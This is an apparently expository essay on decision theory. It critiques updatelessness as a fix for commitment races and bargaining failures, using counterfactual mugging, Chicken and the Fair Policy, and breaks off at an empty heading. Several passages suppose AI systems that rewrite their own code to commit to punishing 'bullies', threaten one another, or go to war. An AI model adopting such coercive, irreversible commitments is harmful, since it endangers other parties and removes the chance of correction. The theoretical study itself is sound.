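# Critiques of updatelessness as a fix for commitment races and bargaining failures

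## Updateless choice and the race to commit

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. Most decision theories assume that the agent learns what it can, revises its beliefs, and then picks the action that looks best by the revised beliefs. Such an agent is updateful. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, which is a full plan with an action for every observation it might make. It picks the policy that is best by its prior, meaning the probabilities it held before it learned anything further, and keeps to that policy whatever it learns.

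Much of the discussion of updatelessness takes place on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. Some contributors there hold that advanced AI systems will be updateless and will therefore avoid reckless commitments and failed bargains. Two critics deny that this follows. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, objected in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (August 2023) that two updateless agents can still end up in a ruinous clash. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024) puts more weight on what an agent loses when it refuses to let new knowledge guide it. Neither critic thinks updatelessness is a silly idea, and a bet is the easiest way to see why.

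### A bet on a coin that has already landed

The bet is called counterfactual mugging, and the dollar amounts here are Soto's. A stranger tells Alice that he will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will ask her for $100 and give her nothing in return. If it lands tails, he will work out whether she would have paid on heads, and give her $1,000 if so. Alice believes all of this. The coin lands heads, and the stranger asks her for the $100.

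Before the toss, paying has the higher expected value. A policy of paying loses $100 half the time and gains $1,000 the other half, so it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. A policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying can still be better if the stranger's predictions are imperfect. Suppose he correctly predicts whether Alice would pay with probability p, whichever policy she has. Paying is then worth 500p − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 500(1 − p) dollars, so paying is worth more when p is above 0.55.

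Once the coin has landed heads, however, Alice will refuse to pay if she follows either of the two best-known decision theories. An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the action with the best effects, and the only effect of paying now is that Alice is $100 poorer. An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the action with the highest expected value conditional on its taking that action. People who pay do well out of the stranger on the whole, but only because of the prize on tails. Alice has seen heads, and everyone who pays after seeing heads is $100 down, so her paying is no evidence that she will get the prize.

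Yet either agent will sign a binding contract if someone offers it before the toss. Signing causes Alice to pay on heads and is also evidence that she will, so the contract is worth $450 to her under either theory, and she would pay a lawyer almost that much to draw it up. The earlier Alice wants to bind the later Alice, although they have exactly the same preferences. They disagree only because the later Alice knows she is not in the tails world and no longer counts it. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, a post on updateless decision theory, calls an agent "dynamically consistent" if its earlier self never wants to restrict its later self in this way. Causal and evidential agents, as usually described, are not dynamically consistent.

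An updateless Alice passes it by paying, without needing a contract. She knows that the coin landed heads and that she won't get her $100 back, but she pays because paying is part of the policy that was best by her prior, which gave heads and tails equal weight.

Whether she is right to do so depends on whether we judge her choice ex ante or ex post. Her expected value is $450 higher than the refuser's given what she believed when choosing a policy, but she ends up $100 worse off given what actually happened. DiGiovanni points out that if success means ex ante expected value, the greater success of updateless agents is no argument for updatelessness, because they are defined as maximising that value.

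An updateless agent can still act on what it observes. A reader of Soto's post gave the example of an agent that pushes a red button when it sees a red light and a blue button when it sees a blue one. An agent can choose this policy from its prior, and the policy makes full use of what the agent sees. Soto agreed, and added that a well-built updateless agent can even decide, from its prior, to behave updatefully. However, it cannot change its mind later about which observations should count.

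### Chicken

Few people will ever meet the stranger with the coin. The same structure turns up, however, wherever one party to a conflict can predict another, and the standard model of such a conflict is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other. Each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Each most wants to dare while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023), use a version in which both drivers suffer a small loss ε, somewhere between 0 and 1, if both swerve. With ε at 0.5, the payoffs are these, with Alice's first in each cell:

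| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Macé and colleagues begin with a lopsided case in which Bob moves first and can perfectly predict how Alice will respond to each of his moves. He picks the move that is best for him given her responses. If Alice is updateful, she will swerve when she sees Bob dare, since −1 is better than −10. Bob predicts this, so he dares and gets 0, while Alice gets −1.

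Now suppose Alice's policy is to dare no matter what she sees. Bob can dare and get −10, or swerve and get −1, so he swerves and Alice gets 0. Her willingness to crash does her no harm, because Bob doesn't dare. As in the coin toss, she does well because of what she would do in a situation where doing it would be terrible for her.

A gentler policy for Alice is to copy Bob, swerving if he swerves and daring if he dares. Bob would then be choosing between −0.5 and −10, so he would swerve, and each would lose only 0.5. But an updateless Alice who is sure that Bob will predict her has no reason to choose this policy, because by her prior copying is worth −0.5 and always daring is worth 0. Updatelessness lets her hold out for an outcome without making her want a fair one.

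### Two ways for cooperation to fail

People who expect clever agents to get along are often thinking of a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This is a collective action problem, in which the players agree on which outcome they want but must find a way to reach it. DiGiovanni's remedy is a conditional commitment, in which each player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does the same. Advanced AI systems could quite plausibly make such commitments and make them believable.

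The same remedy does not work in Chicken. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the table above, every outcome except the crash is Pareto-optimal. Alice prefers the one where only Bob swerves, Bob prefers the one where only Alice swerves, and both rank the outcome where both swerve in between. With ε at 0.5, that middle outcome is worth exactly as much to each of them as a coin toss between the other two. Saying "I will go along with our agreed outcome if you will" does not help players who have not agreed on one. This is a bargaining problem, because the players want different Pareto-optimal outcomes and may fight over which one they get.

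DiGiovanni says that collective action problems come from nature and that greater technical ability tends to solve them, while bargaining problems come from other agents, who may be growing more able at the same time. DiGiovanni grants in a footnote that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. If the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can act on a shared random signal, one of them can hold out for a lottery that favours it, so they face a bargaining problem too.

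Capable agents might still crash, even though both drivers would have preferred any other cell of the table. That preference compares outcomes ex post. When the drivers choose, neither knows for certain what the other will do, and a driver who thinks the other very likely to swerve may find daring a good gamble ex ante. DiGiovanni does expect smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part, but objects that the drivers' shared preference against crashing gives no reason to expect this.

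### Throwing away the steering wheel

The classic way to win at Chicken is to rip out the steering wheel and throw it from the window in full view of the other driver. The other driver must then choose between swerving, for a payoff of −1, and crashing, for −10, and so swerves. The first driver to throw out the wheel wins, but if both do so at once, neither having seen the other do it, they crash.

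In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) generalised from this to a whole class of agents, called consequentialists in a narrow sense. They choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, since they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without hitting back. They are also cowards, since they will give in to a credible threat however outrageous it was to make the threat. When two of them meet, each gains by binding itself before it learns what the other will do. The danger in this commitment race is that both bind themselves too early.

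Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which each agent learns about the other, not to clock time. At any stage, an agent yields to the commitments it has learned of so far, so the outcome depends on whether Alice decides before or after she learns what Bob has done.

As a result, merely thinking about an opponent can weaken a player's position. Alice can lose without seeing Bob throw the wheel out of his window. If she thinks carefully about what sort of driver he is and concludes that he will have thrown it out, she will swerve, just as if she had watched him do it. If Bob can foresee this reasoning, he has even more reason to throw out the wheel. He would have had nothing to gain from doing so if Alice had committed herself before thinking about him.

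Going updateless, in Kokotajlo's phrase, "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once." An agent that resolves to follow whatever policy is best by its present prior has committed itself in every game it will ever play, including games it has never heard of, whereas a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken has committed in only one. This is a great advantage over agents that back down when threatened, so a consequentialist has a strong incentive to become updateless soon. But no real agent has worked out everything that follows from what it knows. It must decide how long to study game theory before it freezes its prior, and stopping early helps it in the race. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from that day on, and later wrote of being glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

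Kokotajlo argues that clever agents could still commit badly, for reasons that have little to do with foolishness. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better individually by committing sooner. They are bargaining over an outcome, but choosing when to commit is a collective action problem. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think for a little while and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war.

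Commitment races seldom lead to disaster among humans, but Kokotajlo gives two reasons why AI systems may be more at risk. Humans are bad at binding themselves, whereas a program can do it by changing its own code, and an AI system may have less reason to worry about its reputation. These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but they do not show that it will arise, and Kokotajlo describes the claims as "weakly held."

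*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) disputes that agents, including an artificial superintelligence (ASI), must hurry to commit. On this view an agent has only two deadlines, and neither is pressing. It must decide before it learns the other players' commitments by simulating them, and before its own deliberations grow too large for anyone else to simulate. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the race takes seconds, but a weaker one to Kokotajlo, who describes the race as the need to meet the first deadline. How much time that deadline leaves depends on whether an agent can think hard about bargaining in general without accidentally learning what its opponents will have done.

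### The case for updatelessness as a cure

Defenders of updatelessness see it as a way to avoid committing too soon, though the discussion so far has made it look like another way of doing so. Their argument should be considered in its strongest form.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which proposes to call updateless theories and their relatives "commitment theory," gives the example of a blackmailer who is a near-perfect predictor. He knows something embarrassing about Alice and threatens to publish it unless she pays him $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he predicts that she will pay. Everyone agrees that Alice should bind herself not to pay if she gets the chance before he predicts her. An updateful Alice has to think of this in time, but an updateless Alice can wait until she is threatened, even if she has never thought about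 blackmail before, and then do what she would have wanted to commit to. If the blackmailer correctly predicts that she will refuse, he won't threaten her.

If that is right, the pressure to commit early disappears. An agent races to commit because it fears that what it learns next will weaken its position. An updateless agent can take its time and learn as much as it likes, since it will not let the knowledge be used against it. One reader told Soto that "updateless agents should not find themselves in commitment races".

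A defender still has to say what an agent should do if its prior was poor. For example, the agent may think of a possibility that its prior left out, which is known as awareness growth. Macé and colleagues propose that the agent should be open-minded, meaning that it should replace its prior with the one it now thinks it should have started from, and follow the policy that is best by that new prior. DiGiovanni criticises the resulting claim that an agent never needs to make commitments for strategic purposes. On this view, when the agent has to act, it can do what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, while ignoring any information that would reduce its bargaining power.

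DiGiovanni thinks this assumes a lot. Updateful reasoning works well almost everywhere, so the agent would have to overcome a strong habit at the critical moment. It would also have to reconstruct what was best ex ante long after the fact, and other agents would have to believe that it is updateless. That last assumption matters a great deal, since in the game against the predictor Alice's policy won only because Bob knew what it was.

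If all of this is granted, though, the defenders have an answer to at least one kind of commitment race. Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because each had settled on one idea of fairness and had never considered the other's. DiGiovanni concedes that open-minded updatelessness would solve the problem if it were only a matter of this kind of ignorance.

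## A wager on a digit of pi: what an agent loses by not learning

Alice could find out how the stranger's coin had landed only by looking. Soto asks what changes if the stranger bets on a digit of pi instead. The stranger lets Alice name a place in the decimal expansion before she knows what it is for, so she has no reason to suspect him of choosing a digit he has already looked up. She names the trillionth. The terms are otherwise the same, with even replacing heads and odd replacing tails.

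Alice does not know the digit and gives each parity a probability of one half. A policy of paying is therefore worth $450 to her, just as it was with the coin. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so she can calculate it without observing anything in the world. This is called logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

Suppose Alice will work out the digit before the stranger returns and then act on what she knows. If the digit is even, she will refuse to pay. If it is odd, the stranger will work out that she would have refused if it were even, and will give her nothing. She gets nothing either way, so by her present beliefs, working out the digit would lower her expected winnings by $450.

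Knowing the digit might also be worth money, as in Soto's example of a quiz-show host who asks for its parity. If the prize were $1,000, a guess would be worth $500 on average and knowing the answer would be worth $1,000. If Alice learns the digit and acts on it everywhere, she gains $500 at the quiz and loses $450 with the stranger, so whether she should learn it depends on how likely she is to meet each. This illustrates what Soto calls a fundamental trade-off. Learning helps an agent act well in the world it is in, but it can lead the agent to abandon a policy that was profitable only because the agent would have followed it in either world.

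If Alice knew exactly what she would face, she could get both benefits by resolving to pay this particular stranger regardless of the digit and using her knowledge of the digit everywhere else. But agents seldom know which situations they will face, what a given fact will help them with, or even which facts there are to learn. The same question arises for every other fact an agent might learn, such as the hundredth digit of pi or Fermat's Last Theorem.

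### Must an updateless agent avoid information?

An updateless Alice seems to lose nothing by working out the digit. She can see that it is even and pay anyway, just as she paid after seeing heads. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made this objection in a comment on Soto's article. He did not recognise updatelessness in the description of an agent that refuses to learn things. An updateless agent, he argued, reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent is willing to take a loss to punish it for knowing something.

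Soto agreed, and admitted to having perhaps unfairly caricatured updateless agents as "scared" of information. In the restated problem, an agent must decide in advance which facts its later actions may depend on, and how. If its actions depend on too many facts, other agents can exploit the dependence, but if they depend on too few, the agent will sometimes respond badly to its circumstances. No rule works for every agent regardless of its beliefs, so each must rely on its own prior, which may be poor.

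Yudkowsky is right that the best policy by Alice's prior is to calculate the digit, use it on the quiz show and ignore it when the stranger calls. But she can choose that policy only if her prior includes both situations, and Soto worries about the situations it leaves out.

An updateless agent never decides wrongly by its own prior. One reader was surprised that such an agent could do badly in ways that were predictable in advance, and Soto replied that they are not predictable from the agent's prior. Only someone who knows more can see the mistake. Soto's example is an agent that thinks about commitment races for three seconds and then commits to being aggressive, without knowing what it has failed to consider. The agent can't wait until it knows enough either, because there is always more to learn and it is hard to tell beforehand what will help.

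### Learning everything first

Soto concludes that the natural remedy, learning everything and then choosing which information to use, runs into the same problem, because the procedure for choosing must itself either depend on that information or not. Suppose Alice calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and only then decides whether to act on it. If she takes into account that the digit is even, she will see that ignoring it costs her $100 and brings her nothing, so she will act on it and refuse to pay. If she decides without regard to the digit, she is going by her prior, and calculating the digit has made no difference to her choice.

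One reader suggested sealing off the dangerous information in a separate part of the agent's mind. This runs into the same difficulty, because something has to inspect the information and decide whether to pass it on. If the inspector reasons as the agent does, its decision already depends on what it found.

An agent can also commit to ignoring only some facts. Soto arranges the possible commitments in a lattice, with one for each set of facts the agent might ignore, from none of them to all of them. Three facts give eight commitments, which cannot all be ranked from least to most updateless. Ignoring only the digit of pi, for example, is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only a coin toss. A real agent cannot survey the lattice before choosing a commitment, because working out what a commitment would involve is already a way of learning.

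Soto does not think this is hopeless. An agent might notice that discoveries in some areas are usually safe, and rules of thumb like that might work so well that advanced systems have no trouble coordinating. But Soto claims that nobody has good grounds to be confident that they will.

### Thinking freely but ignoring observations

A commenter on Soto's article proposed that the agent update on its calculations but stay updateless about its observations. It would pay when the coin landed heads, but refuse once it had worked out that the digit was even. The commenter accepted losing the bet on pi, thinking such bets rare, because the agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. If such a bet seemed likely, the agent could commit to paying beforehand, for instance by building another agent that would pay.

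Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between what an agent calculates and what it observes, a doubt that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. The commenter thought the line was clear given a prior over possible universes and a channel for observations, since whatever the agent works out internally is then calculation. The commenter added that agents can discuss borderline cases. Soto did not rely much on this objection and was willing to assume that all relevant agents would draw the line in the same place.

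Soto's other objection is more serious. Even if everyone agrees where the line is, some agents may not respect it. An agent guided by its calculations will back down when it works out that an opponent is committed, which gives opponents a reason to commit early. If every agent could be sure that the others had given up the advantage of committing early, each might give it up too. Soto thinks this is possible but not very likely, since agents may start from quite different priors and commit before their beliefs converge.

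The commenter asked why it would matter if a few agents were updateless about logic, and wanted a realistic bargain in which this was useful. Soto's discussion of bargaining had read more like a case where it leads to terrible decisions. Soto pointed out that building an agent to pay would mean choosing the commitment before having thought much about anything. The commenter replied that the proposal was meant as a patch, and accepted that it gives up some value.

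That loss is acceptable if bets on pi are rare. It is harder to accept that the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. In the race to throw away the steering wheel, Alice could lose just by working out what Bob would have done. If she lets her reasoning guide her, she would do better to commit before she starts to reason. Kokotajlo, commenting on open-minded updatelessness, thought it plausible that ignoring observations alone would ease commitment races, but expected the races to continue through agents' reasoning.

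### Keeping an open mind

*Open-minded updatelessness* instead lets the agent repair its prior. Its example returns to the lopsided game of Chicken, where always daring was Alice's best policy against a Bob who could predict her. Macé and colleagues add a "crazy" type of Bob, who dares whatever Alice's policy is.

Suppose first that Alice knows about both types and assigns probability p to the crazy one. If she always dares, an ordinary Bob swerves and she gets 0, while a crazy Bob crashes into her and she gets −10. Her expected payoff is −10p. If she swerves whenever Bob dares, an ordinary Bob predicts this and dares, and a crazy Bob dares anyway, so she gets −1 in either case. She should swerve when Bob dares if p is above 1/10, and always dare if it is below.

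Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy drivers. Under her prior, anyone who can predict that she will always dare is certain to swerve, so she adopts the policy of always daring. Then Bob dares. She can't account for this by revising her beliefs in the ordinary way, because she has already assigned all her probability to the possibilities she had thought of. But seeing him dare makes her think of crazy drivers.

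A closed-minded Alice ignores the new possibility, keeps to her plan and crashes, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have assigned to the crazy type at the outset. If her answer is one half, always daring had an expected payoff of −5, so she swerves.

This is still quite different from being updateful. An updateful Alice swerves as soon as she sees Bob dare, whatever type she thinks he is. The open-minded Alice drives straight on if she decides that she should have started with a probability of 1/20, because always daring was then worth −0.5, which is better than −1.

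An ordinary Bob can exploit Alice's open-mindedness because he predicts her whole policy, including what she will do once she thinks of the crazy type. If he foresees that she will then give that type a probability above 1/10, he dares in order to make her think of it. She swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same Bob.

*Open-minded updatelessness* considers a variant that prevents this, in which the agent keeps an open mind except where that would let others exploit it. In this game the agent would always dare, which is worth −5 if p is one half. Macé and colleagues think this variant puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. Once Alice knows about crazy drivers, she believes that swerving when dared was the better policy all along. If she had known about them from the start, she would have chosen that policy then, and an ordinary Bob would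 have benefited in the same way.

Kokotajlo asked what, if anything, the proposal achieves, since a bully can threaten an open-minded agent, expanding its awareness and making it give in. Agents might also race to do outlandish things to get into each other's priors. Jesse Clifton, a co-author, replied that the proposal makes it safe to think. An agent that is afraid to think further may commit itself based on a "dumb" prior. An open-minded agent can keep discovering possibilities, because it judges its policy by the prior it would have had if it had known of them all. Others have an incentive to make it aware only of things it would have wanted to know about from the start.

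This is a good reply if Alice sets the new probability well. But suppose that only one driver in a thousand is crazy. Always daring is then worth −0.01. If Alice splits her probability evenly between the two types, she will swerve, for a payoff of −1, including against almost every ordinary Bob who can predict her. Macé and colleagues mention an even split only as an unrealistic illustration and don't say how she should choose the probability.

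The choice is even harder when the new possibility is mathematical. Kokotajlo doubted that an agent can set aside what it has observed, keep what it has worked out, and recover the prior it should have had. Suppose Alice hears of a theorem and its proof at the same moment. She then has to decide what probability she should have given the theorem before she heard of it. For the parity of a digit, one half is a natural answer, but there is no accepted method for theorems in general. The reply to Kokotajlo was that every decision theory that relies on priors about logic has this problem. That is fair, but it means that open-mindedness helps Alice least with the kind of fact from which Soto's argument began.

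### Does open-mindedness escape the trade-off?

Soto doubts that open-mindedness avoids the trade-off. On Soto's reading, it takes the trade-off for granted and explores which partial commitments look best given what people now know of game theory, that is, by their present prior. Clifton replied in a comment under the article that if an agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could hurt it, such as other agents who would punish it, open-minded reasoning can itself recommend stopping. Clifton agreed with Soto to that extent, but denied that this counts against open-mindedness as a standard for how agents ought to choose. If the agent knows of no such reason, Clifton argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good, so the agent may as well stay open-minded.

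Clifton and Soto disagree less than they seem to. *Open-minded updatelessness* itself gives conditions under which an agent might want to close its mind. Open-mindedness might take too much computation, or lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it now rejects. Other agents might also respond better to a closed-minded policy, which may be easier to simulate and therefore a more effective commitment. The agent must judge from its prior whether it is in one of these situations, so Soto can be right that meeting the standard involves a gamble even if Clifton is right about the standard itself.

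Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues for open-mindedness in updateless decision theory (UDT) on other grounds. Suppose the stranger returns every week with the same offer on the same coin toss, asking for $100 each time. Had the coin landed the other way, he would have brought $10,000 every week instead. By Alice's prior, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 each week, so an updateless Alice pays forever. After 100 weeks, she has paid $10,000 to benefit a world that never came about and, if the stranger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, was never possible.

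Some of Demski's readers were happy to keep paying, and one thought the case was no different from a single bet with a recurring payment. Demski later conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and relied more on another example, Lizard World.

Suppose that Alice's prior gave her a 50% chance of being born on Earth and a 50% chance of being born on a planet of lizards who value updateful behaviour for its own sake. The lizards will reward her if her policy is to refuse bets like the stranger's. At the original stakes, paying on Earth is worth $450, so any lizard reward worth more than $450 makes refusing the better policy by her prior. Alice has lived on Earth all her life and has never seen such a lizard. If she is updateless, she still acts on her prior and refuses the stranger's bet when the lizards' reward is large enough.

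An agent that must learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which will include many strange worlds. One reader suggested that these might cancel out, with lizards punishing a given policy in as many worlds as they reward it. Demski admitted overstating the case but thought exact cancellation unlikely. Another reader pointed out that a prior can also mislead an updateful agent, for example if the agent believes that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed but argued that updateless agents have both this problem and the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to get rid of.

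According to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, then, the familiar claim that updateless agents handle counterfactual mugging well tacitly assumes that the agent has somehow learned it is facing one. Demski suggests a condition called eventual learning. At each time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it would have after its first f(t) observations, where f(t) can lag well behind t but must grow without limit. Such an agent can still pay up on a fresh coin, but it eventually takes every particular fact into account, so it stops paying on the old toss and disregards the lizards.

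Demski's condition requires more than Macé and colleagues do. Their agent revises its prior when it thinks of a new possibility or, as Clifton explained in a comment on Demski's post, when it reflects on how to set priors. Seeing how a coin landed is neither, so their Alice would keep paying every week.

An agent that learns, even slowly, is no longer dynamically consistent. If it will one day stop paying, it has a reason to bind itself now to continue. Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary critic, who adds that an updateless agent departs from what is best in its actual circumstances only when it has good reason to. But a reason drawn from the prior is good only if the prior deserves trust.

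Demski illustrates this with an AI system that is to act on humanity's prior. Its designers have narrowed that prior to two candidates and cannot tell which is right, though the system could find out. In one of the two cases, a system that stays updateless between the candidates will cause a catastrophe. Surely the designers want it to find out which is right and act accordingly. Demski argues that people are in much the same position with their own priors and should treat them the same way.

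A reader objected that an ordinary updateless system could manage this, since "find out which candidate is right and act on it" is itself a policy. Demski replied with the example of a system that is unsure whether humans value puppies or rainbows. It can create 100 units of value if the answer is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies, and it gives each answer a probability of one half. Finding out and acting accordingly is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while making rainbows regardless is worth only 50. But suppose each hypothesis also assigns full value to what the system would do in the world where the other is true. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, so the updateless system makes rainbows whatever it discovers. The reader found such hypotheses hard to make sense of. Demski responded that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to rule out without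 learning.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also sketches a way to limit the payments without fixing a date for them to stop. Suppose Alice has $500 and the stranger will call five times. Her two possible selves, the one who pays and the one who would have collected, strike a bargain that maximises the product of their final wealth. If she pays twice, the product is $300 × $20,500, or 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.10 million, and paying every time gives zero because it ruins her, so she pays twice and then stops. Demski calls the idea hand-wavy, and it has an obvious gap, since in a single mugging the self who pays gets nothing in return and has no motive to bargain.

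Demski makes a good case that agents should learn, but it doesn't show that they can escape Soto's trade-off. Soto says that their joint work left what exactly to update on as a free parameter. In eventual learning, that parameter is the lag. An agent that learns too slowly may spend most of its life trying to please the lizards, while one that learns with no lag is updateful and will refuse the stranger the first time he asks.

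## Two updateless agents in a game of Chicken

Alice won the lopsided game of Chicken with a policy of always daring, because Bob predicted it and gave way. DiGiovanni asks what happens if Bob is updateless too.

DiGiovanni grants for the sake of argument that both drivers are open-mindedly updateless and that each can prove it to the other. DiGiovanni also agrees that this may rule out commitments that are merely ill considered.

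But Alice can end up in a crash even if she is well aware that Bob might dare. She refuses to let her choice depend on whether he does, because he would dare if he could count on her to swerve in response. Bob refuses to let his choice depend on hers for the same reason. Each must therefore guess what the other will do, as in ordinary Chicken, where both drivers choose at once. Alice could make an exception and swerve for anyone who proves to be updateless, but that would give every driver who wanted her out of the way a reason to become updateless.

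To Alice, an updateless Bob who has settled on daring is like the crazy driver in *Open-minded updatelessness*, who dares whatever her policy is. But Bob may have reached his policy by the same reasoning Alice used to reach hers.

### When daring looks like a good bet

DiGiovanni's argument contains no figures, so the probabilities here are illustrative. The payoffs come from the table above. Let q be the probability, by Alice's prior, that Bob will swerve. If she dares, she gets 0 when he swerves and −10 when he doesn't, so her expected payoff is −10(1 − q). If she swerves, she gets −0.5 when he swerves and −1 when he doesn't, so her expected payoff is −0.5q − (1 − q), or 0.5q − 1. Daring has the higher expected payoff when q is above 18/19, or about 0.947.

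Suppose both drivers put q at 0.98. Each expects −0.2 from daring and −0.51 from swerving, so both dare and both get −10. Each chose correctly by their own prior and had allowed for a 2% chance of a crash. Suppose instead that Alice puts q at 0.98 and Bob puts it at 0.90. Bob expects −1 from daring and −0.55 from swerving, so he swerves. Alice still dares, so she gets 0 and he gets −1.

The drivers who crashed shared a prior, but it was inaccurate. Game theorists often study the case where beliefs are accurate. In Chicken, this gives a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which each driver dares at random with a probability that the other correctly expects, and neither can do better by changing. Both must then be indifferent between daring and swerving, so each dares one time in 19, and they crash one time in 361.

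Drivers need to be more confident that the other will swerve before they dare if a crash is worse. If the crash payoff were -100 for each driver instead of -10, daring would be the better choice only when q was above 198/199, or about 0.995. The two drivers who put q at 0.98 would then both swerve, but a driver with q above the threshold would still dare. DiGiovanni's argument therefore shows that updateless agents can end up in conflict, depending on their priors, but not that they often will. Soto, who makes a similar argument, also says it is unclear how common such priors are.

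### Deciding without looking

Demski made much the same point earlier, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). Demski argues that an updateless agent wants to move first in every game, so that everyone else must react to the rules it sets. It can do this against updateful opponents, but when two updateless agents meet, "both agents race to decide how to decide first." Each wants to know how the other's behaviour depends on its own, but must settle on a policy before finding out. Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing an action, and each agent must do it sooner.

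Demski compares this to two people writing their decisions on slips of paper without seeing each other's. Updateful agents may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can draw on their experience of similar opponents. Demski also sees no reason for two updateless agents to start from the same prior. Assuming a common prior is often reasonable for people, because they have spent a long time learning about much the same world. Updateless agents set aside what they have learned, which removes the main reason to expect their priors to agree.

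Philosophers knew long before this that two drivers can crash if each reasons as if the other will adapt. Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) discusses a rule that judges each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent foresaw it and gave the best reply. In Chicken, Alice gets 0 if she dares, because Bob's best reply is to swerve, and −1 if she swerves, because his best reply is to dare. Under this rule, she dares. Bob does the same, and they die in a head-on crash.

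Gibbard traces the mistake to two ways of reading "if". Suppose he has won prizes of $58 and $67, and will collect them only if he ticks the correct total on a multiple-choice test. Because he is good at arithmetic, he can reasonably think, "If I am going to tick $130, then $130 is the right answer," but it would be silly to tick $130 for that reason. Similarly, a driver who expects to be understood can think, "If I am going to dare, the other driver expects me to." It does not follow that if she were to dare, the other driver would have expected it and swerved.

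When Bob really could predict Alice's policy, though, he would swerve if she chose to dare. The rule fails when both drivers rely on it and neither is adapting. DiGiovanni's drivers can avoid this mistake, knowing that they are moving simultaneously, and still dare because they think the odds are good.

### Demanding only what is fair

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who are in some sense idiots would get into commitment races. In a comment on Kokotajlo's article, he imagined that he and another player must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6), and so gains nothing by making the demand, however early.

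DiGiovanni calls this approach the Fair Policy. An agent that follows it asks only for a fair share and is more likely to refuse greedier demands. Even if everyone who makes a fair demand has the same split in mind, which DiGiovanni is willing to assume, the policy solves the problem only if virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the others adjust their demands to those who do.

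Agents under pressure to commit before they can talk cannot simply agree to be fair. They would all adopt a fair policy only if they reasoned so similarly that each could regard its own choice as settling what the others choose. If Alice were sure that Bob's choice would mirror hers, she would compare −0.5 if both swerve with −10 if neither does, and would swerve.

DiGiovanni doubts that agents will be so alike. They may face important bargains before they are very capable. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or calculate with different shortcuts. Capable agents do tend to converge on the methods that work best, but the best way to bargain depends on the other party. An agent that has mostly met pushovers will learn different lessons than one that has mostly met bullies. A comment under *UDT shows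 that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* gives the extreme case of a rock labelled "straight", for which an agent with any sane decision theory swerves. Two followers of an ideal theory would get a symmetrical result against each other, perhaps by flipping a shared coin, so the rock does better against a follower than another follower would.

These are good reasons to doubt full convergence, but even slight convergence may be enough to deter an agent from daring. Suppose Alice assigns probability s to Bob's choice mirroring hers, and is certain that he will swerve otherwise. Daring is then worth −10s and swerving is worth −0.5, so she swerves if s is above 1/20. If a crash were worth −2 instead of −10, s would have to be above 1/4. So if a crash is bad enough, even a modest suspicion that Bob thinks as she does should make her swerve. DiGiovanni replies that if Alice is confident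 that Bob will yield, she has an incentive to make her reasoning independent of his. The more she expects this kind of reasoning to make him swerve, the more confident she can be that he will.

The Fair Policy can still work against agents who don't adopt it, if they respond to it. If Bob knows that Alice will refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable, he has good reason not to make one. But Alice committed to fairness without looking at Bob's policy, because she didn't want him to exploit her. DiGiovanni asks why she should be confident that Bob will look at hers. Bob may make a large unconditional demand because he thinks many agents give in to such demands. Alice's firmness then cannot deter him, and it exposes both of them to a clash.

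Kokotajlo pointed out to DiGiovanni that nobody profits from threatening an agent that never gives in. DiGiovanni agreed, but replied that the agent may still suffer if someone carries out a threat that was a good bet when they committed to it. Yudkowsky later agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, which ruled out some naive proposals.

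### Making bullies regret it

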